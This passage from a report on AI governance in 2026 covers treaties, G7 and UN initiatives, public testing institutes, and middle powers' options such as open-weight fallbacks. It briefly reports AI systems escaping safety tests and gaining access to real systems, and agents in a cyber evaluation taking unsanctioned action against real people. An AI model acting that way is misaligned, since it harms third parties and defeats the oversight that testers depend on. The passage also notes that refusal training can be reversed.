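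The convention had not taken effect by late October 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a Dutch government treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. At least four more signatories therefore have to ratify, and the EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state. A Council of Europe leaflet counts every G7 country as a signatory, but the database lists France, Germany and Italy only through the EU.

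The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act, which it had passed two years before ratifying the convention. For the EU, the convention is almost the shallow treaty that Downs and colleagues describe. Norway promised to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The convention could change more in a country that has no AI law, if the country ratifies it and takes the duty seriously.

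The convention may reach further than the AI Act on one point. Both exclude research on systems not yet available for use, but the convention's exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which agents hacked outside companies and exposed people's private data might well be covered by the convention. Even then, the duty would fall on a government that had ratified the convention, not on the developer.

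#### The Hiroshima code and the UN dialogue

The G7 addressed companies directly. Its Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release, reporting their limits and protecting them against theft. The code set higher standards for developers than most G7 countries' laws did at the time. This seems to contradict Underdal's law, but the code was voluntary, like the Seoul commitments that followed it, so a reluctant government gave up nothing by agreeing.

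In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a system for companies to publish reports on how they follow the code. The reports make comparisons easier, and a regulator could use them as a starting point for its own questions. But no one can punish a company for a poor report or for not submitting one.

The United Nations has the opposite problem, because it includes nearly every government. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's statement there, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called the meeting the first gathering of all UN members specifically to discuss AI governance. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding rules.

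Shortly before the meeting, Chatham House wrote that minimal global governance might include monitoring, information sharing, technical measures such as "kill switches", and emergency channels between governments. It called even this a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies, and suggested that other countries use the dialogue to build shared evidence and cooperate regionally. Four months later, the UN's secretary-general was still asking countries to establish safeguards, this time within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

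### A treaty that grew stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, also began with modest terms. It gave developed countries until the end of the 1990s to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

| Year | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve the use of five CFCs |
| 1990 | End their use by 2000, and create a fund to help developing countries |
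| 1992 | Bring the developed countries' deadline forward to 1996 |
| 2016 | Cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate |

The treaty was designed to be easy to tighten. Once a chemical is on the list, a two-thirds majority can speed up its elimination, and the decision binds even countries that voted against it. In practice, the parties have reached these decisions by consensus, but a country that refused to compromise would risk losing a vote. By contrast, an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government can block changes that would strengthen the convention.

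The Montreal Protocol also required its parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, and the fund paid poorer countries for the cost of switching. These measures gave reluctant governments more reason to join, and Trager and colleagues want to create similar incentives for AI.

American companies helped as well. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its producers feared further rules at home that would not apply to their foreign competitors. In 1986 they announced their support for international limits. Like the countries in the second example, they were more willing to accept strict rules if everyone else had to follow them.

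Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers, most of them in a handful of countries. But chemists could measure CFCs in the air, and the producers could develop substitutes to sell. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and a developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing equally profitable to replace it. Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's voting and trade rules for AI more easily than they could make its dangers measurable or provide profitable substitutes.

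### A standards body led by the United States

On 17 June 2026, leaders at the G7 summit in Evian had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter".

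Hemmadi (2026) reports in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* that Altman proposed a forum where countries could set standards together. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, and reportedly said that Washington could take the lead. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere described a consensus on finding "a way to align standards between the democracies".

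American leadership would solve the problem of participation, since most frontier developers would be inside the system from the start. But the United States, the least willing party, would also chair the negotiations. Other members could set stricter rules if the body's standards were only minimums, but not if they had to accept the same standard in return for access to American models, which officials were discussing that week for "trusted partners".

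#### Would the companies be writing their own rules?

Brookings, which discloses donations from Google and Meta, calls the proposal "obviously self-serving" because a single standard would spare companies the cost of complying with many national laws. It still wants the G7 to accept the proposal, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and someone enforces them. Otherwise, companies would only appear to be accountable.

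In September, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that AI companies had also privately discussed creating their own safety body while their leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. Governments need the developers' knowledge, but a company that helps write a test can choose one that its own models pass or that smaller competitors cannot afford.

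Companies can also weaken rules that a government writes. Chatham House notes that the American order of 2 June originally gave the government 90 days to test models before release, and that lobbying reportedly reduced this to 30. Excluding companies from drafting would not end their influence, though a public process would make that influence easier to see.

Brookings offers two precedents from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It has no treaty behind it, but banks are wary of dealing with countries on its blacklist. The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. In both cases, however, public officials write the standards, whereas the AI companies want to help write the standards for AI.

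Basel also shows the danger of relying on companies' own estimates. Its 2004 rules let large banks use internal models to calculate how risky their loans were, and a bank with a lower estimate could hold less capital. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee limited how far those calculations could reduce a bank's capital requirement. Frontier safety frameworks similarly let developers assess their own risks, and an international body that only collected these frameworks would repeat the mistake.

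### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has since turned Carney's comparison into a proposal. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Solomon discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after raising AI safety with other G20 countries. The board would evaluate AI models before their release.

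The Financial Stability Board is a modest model for an international AI board. Its decisions do not bind its members, who are mostly finance ministries, central banks and regulators. They agree on standards, review one another's progress and publish the results. This works reasonably well because each member already has legal power over its own banks. Most members of an AI board would have no such power over a frontier developer, so the board would need either American cooperation or a promise by its members to keep untested models out of their markets.

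According to Uuk, the open letter that urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully also asked them to back Canada's plan. On 3 December, Solomon was still saying that countries needed to set up the board quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### The countries that signed in September

On 22 September, the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, with outside experts given enough access to judge the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents. The signatories also wanted UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI reached agreed levels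 of capability.

These demands go well beyond the Hiroshima code, partly because the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, which have the most to lose, did not sign the statement. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time. It did so even though Anthropic, a leading US developer, had proposed a global body similar to the one the countries called for, as *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes.

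The statement referred to AI systems that had recently escaped safety tests and gained access to real systems. In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis. The summer's incidents partly tested this argument. They brought 21 countries together but did not persuade either of the two governments that matter most.

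The American refusal reflects more than a preference for lax rules. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The administration is willing to make demands of its own companies, but it does not want other countries to vote on those demands. Underdal's law accounts only for how much each government wants to do, while this dispute is also about who decides.

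### The EU's renewed push

The EU tried again in November. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it hoped an agreement had become more likely after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

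Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency for this, but says Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 includes both, along with India, Brazil and South Africa, whereas the G7 excludes China. The G20's wider membership makes a strong agreement harder to reach, but much more useful if countries reach one.

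A new majority in Congress cannot make a treaty by itself, because the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. Congress could do more through ordinary legislation, although the president could veto it. If it passed one of the three frontier AI bills, the United States would have binding rules of its own, and an international minimum at the same level would require little more of its developers. Those developers would also have a reason to want their foreign competitors under the same rules, as American chemical companies did in 1986.

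## What can a country without a leading AI developer do?

An international agreement could take years, and meanwhile a country with no frontier developer still has to buy, test and run AI tools. Woodward and Rogoyski propose a layered strategy of partial protections, so that if one fails, another still works. The protections are negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computers for running models, open-weight models as a fallback, pooled regional capacity, skilled people and basic cyber security. They consider building a frontier model unrealistic for any state outside the United States and China.

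The strategy mainly addresses the risk that a country could lose the AI models that defend its networks while attackers keep theirs. It therefore does more to keep AI available than to control how AI treats its users. This fits Leicht's advice that middle powers should prepare for AI that others build. However, a government that wants safer chatbots for children still needs law and testing.

| Option | What it protects against | Rough cost | What it leaves to others |
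|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing institute | Buying or allowing a model without knowing what it can do | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Developers decide which models it sees before release |
| Guarantees of access | Sudden loss of foreign models | Mainly diplomatic concessions | The home government can break its promise |
| Domestic computers | Foreign cut-offs and foreign access to sensitive data | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips and, usually, someone else's model |
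| Open-weight models | Withdrawal of a model already in use | Under $10 million to adapt one | Whether the developer releases the next version |
| Pooled regional capacity | Costs too high for one country | Shared among members | Agreement with partners, and imported chips |
| Building a frontier model | Foreign control over how the model behaves | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Chips and the machines that make them |

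The dollar figures are Woodward and Rogoyski's orders of magnitude, and the real costs will depend on how much a country wants to run.

### Testing by a public institute

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models but better than the previous month's leading open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

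The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The result is therefore most relevant to small, poorly protected organisations, which every country has. A government with no specialists of its own could read the assessment for free and warn its hospitals and councils.

The two institutes published their findings a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its parameters. A warning could still have affected the release, but neither institute could order a company in Beijing to delay it.

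How much a public tester can learn depends heavily on the developer. Anyone can buy an account and question a chatbot, but filters will block many of the most important tests. The institutes tested the American models with those safeguards disabled, to measure the most the models could do. An outside tester needs the developer's help to do this, because the developer controls the system the model runs on. Hosting arrangements for Kimi K3 limited the institutes to a selection of tests, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

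Schwab and colleagues found that AISI depends on companies choosing to submit their models, and in September 2026 a White House request was enough to interrupt that access. This dependence gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding, and its results are unflattering. According to the UK government, two years of testing found that safeguards were improving but every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

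Once a developer releases a model's parameters, a public institute can run the full set of tests without anyone's permission. This makes such models the easiest to test independently, but nobody can recall them if the results are bad.

Testing also carries risks. AISI disclosed that during its routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. A country that sets up an institute has to pay for secure facilities as well as specialists.

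Smaller countries can share some of the work of testing AI models. An international network of public testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice. But testers in London are unlikely to check whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in Swahili, so a small institute would probably achieve more by testing how models perform in local languages and services than by repeating British work on hacking. Its findings would also matter more if the government refused to buy models that failed.

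### Guarantees of access

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate assurances for AI like those they seek for energy and defence supplies. The developer's home country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, make exceptions for them and provide a remedy if it cut them off.

Such guarantees can give a country more reliable access to AI but reduce its freedom to choose other suppliers. To secure an agreement with the United States for an enormous AI campus, the United Arab Emirates had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

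The guarantee may also fail when the country needs it most. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. A promise of thirty days' notice may be easier to keep. It would give a hospital time to move to another system, though it would not preserve access.

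One objection to Woodward and Rogoyski's argument is that the American export order of June 2026 was a one-off, since foreign users regained some access within weeks, exemptions followed, and the American government is under intense commercial pressure. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The White House's request about British testing, made a month after they wrote in August, supports their view.

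They also suggest precautions that need no treaty. An organisation should have at least two independent suppliers, preferably with different home countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. It should ask for notice of withdrawal in its contracts and regularly practise switching to the reserve model. Using several suppliers costs more, but many organisations already do so because prices and models change often.

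### Open-weight models as insurance

A ministry that can run a downloaded model on its own machines does not need the developer's permission to keep using it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such models as a dependable base because the provider cannot change or withdraw them. Running them locally can also keep sensitive data from the developer.

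The developer loses the same control over everyone else's copies, so it can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak filter or recall a dangerous model. Anyone with the parameters can often reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI stresses that these losses are permanent.

A ministry that runs its own copy of an open model can replace some of the developer's safeguards by adding filters and keeping logs, but it has to employ people to do so. When researchers discover a new way to make the model misbehave, the ministry must find out and fix the problem itself. It can do nothing about a copy that criminals run in another country. A country may therefore benefit from using an openly released model and still be harmed by others who use it.

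The value of this insurance depends on how capable the open-weight fallback is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, and AISI have also measured the gap in hacking ability.

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
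|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |

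A three-month gap matters little to a school or tax office, which may take longer than that to approve a purchase, but it matters more to people defending a power grid. A government that avoids Chinese models faces about three more months of delay.

Newer tests suggest that the gap in hacking ability has stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 was one of the two Anthropic models that the June order barred foreigners from using. Less than five months after that order, anyone could download a model with similar results on those tests.

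This strengthens the objection that export controls on models are futile, and that fears of dependence are therefore exaggerated. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that technology gets past such controls, as encryption got past American restrictions in the 1990s. But a control that eventually fails can still deny a country access for months while its attackers improve. The two sides are partly discussing different users, since a five-month wait could be serious for a cybersecurity agency and trivial for a library.

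Others object that AI's hacking ability may level off, in which case an older model would be good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski say they would welcome this but would not plan on it. They cite British tests in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of an attack as its predecessor from 18 months earlier.

Governments could also limit the supply of open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese ones, two groups of technology companies publicly defended open models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to policymakers that week. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, says in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the US government considered a ban and decided against it. China could likewise stop its companies from releasing future models.

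Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained copies of AI models at home instead of relying on a website or a foreign cloud company. A government should also check that the licence allows its intended use. TechInformed reports, for example, that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence.

### Computers at home and in the region

Storing a model costs little compared with running it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised AI chips working together. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments build enough computing capacity for sensitive public services and essential infrastructure. They distinguish this from the far larger capacity needed to train a frontier model.

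A domestic data centre protects against a foreign company closing an account, but it may leave a country dependent in other ways. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A buyer can judge its dependence by asking whether the system would keep working without the supplier's staff, software updates and cloud accounts.

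A reserve is more likely to be worth its cost when more services share it. Suppose losing an AI tool would cost a health service $2 million a day in extra staff, and there is a 10% chance each year of an 18-day interruption. The expected loss is $3.6 million a year (0.1 × 18 × $2 million), so a reserve that prevented three-quarters of it would save the service an average of $2.7 million a year. If the reserve cost $20 million a year to run, it would not be worthwhile for one such service, but eight sharing it would save $21.6 million a year between them.

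Several countries could share the cost, as EU members do with public supercomputers. The EU also plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, compared with some 550,000 in the American company SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. European projects would still import their chips and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity.

Countries that share a supercomputer can take turns using it to test or adapt models, but this does not work in an emergency that hits all of them at once, such as an export order against all foreigners. A regional reserve therefore needs enough capacity for all its members' essential services, or an agreement about whose services come first.

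Countries can also use domestic and regional computers to train models that the market neglects. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, training data and code. Outsiders can inspect much more of such a model than of a closed commercial one, even if it is less capable. For most countries, it would be cheaper to adapt an existing open-weight model to their languages. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost less than $10 million.

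### The price of a frontier model

By July 2026, the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A 2024 Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The final training run is only part of what it costs to develop a leading AI model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of the models it released and the rest to experiments and other research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably paid for serving customers. Even so, Britain's £2 billion programme to expand public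 computing by 2030 would cover less than a month of spending at that rate. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Outside estimates of training costs may be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published data on Anthropic's training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) then highlighted the company's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though a commenter noted that the largest might have used more. The company's statement adds to the doubts about South Korea's threshold for safety duties, which is also 10²⁶. A newcomer would not necessarily be able to match Anthropic cheaply, because it would first have to learn to use computing power as efficiently.

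Matching an old model is much easier than catching up with the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a frontier model costs $100 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost about $4 million in three years, even if chips became no cheaper. If the cost of frontier training kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, its historical rate, the newest model would by then cost nearly $1.4 billion.

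A determined country could build a useful model a few years behind the leaders. But it could probably download an equally good one for free, so the main reasons to build would be to choose the training data, train local experts and have a model of its own if developers stop releasing theirs openly.

### A health service buys a chatbot

The health ministry of a country of 20 million people might buy a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines, built by a local company on an American developer's closed model. The ministry could use national law, the contract and local testing, and the developer would have its own safety policy.

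| Risk | National law | Contract | Local testing | Developer's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice in the local language | Compensation and penalties | Accuracy targets and a right to end the service | Finds common errors | General safety training |
| Misuse of patients' records | Data-protection rules | A ban on using them for training | Checks what data leave the country | Privacy terms the developer can revise |
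| An update that makes answers worse | A duty to retest, if the law includes one | Notice, and a period on the old version | Repeats the original tests | The developer decides when to update |
| A user seeking help with a weapon | Punishes the user | Requires the local company to report abuse | Needs rare expertise | Filters and monitoring, the main protection |
| An export order from the home country | No power over the foreign government | Refunds and help with moving | Checks that the reserve works | No protection |

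The first risk is the most common and the one the ministry can do most about on its own. But testing has limits even when the testers have full access. Suppose they ask 3,000 realistic questions and find no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 0.1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the testers could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. At 20,000 conversations a day, however, a rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost 20 dangerous answers daily. To be equally confident that there was less than one a day, they would need to ask about 60,000 questions and find no dangerous answers.

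None of the four protections would catch rarer errors. An injured patient could get compensation under the law. The ministry could reduce the danger by having nurses review answers about children or high doses, but that would take some of the staff time the chatbot was meant to save.

A ministry that uses a foreign developer's model could switch to an open-weight model on domestic computers. An export order could then no longer stop the service, and the model would change only when the ministry chose. But the ministry, instead of the developer, would have to guard against misuse by running filters, reading logs and watching for newly discovered weaknesses.

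Neither choice protects the hospitals from criminals who use another AI model to break into their computers. These criminals don't need access to the chatbot, and the ministry has no contract with their model's supplier. Against such attacks, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend installing security updates, controlling passwords and monitoring networks. They think these measures would almost certainly protect a country with little money better than training a model would.
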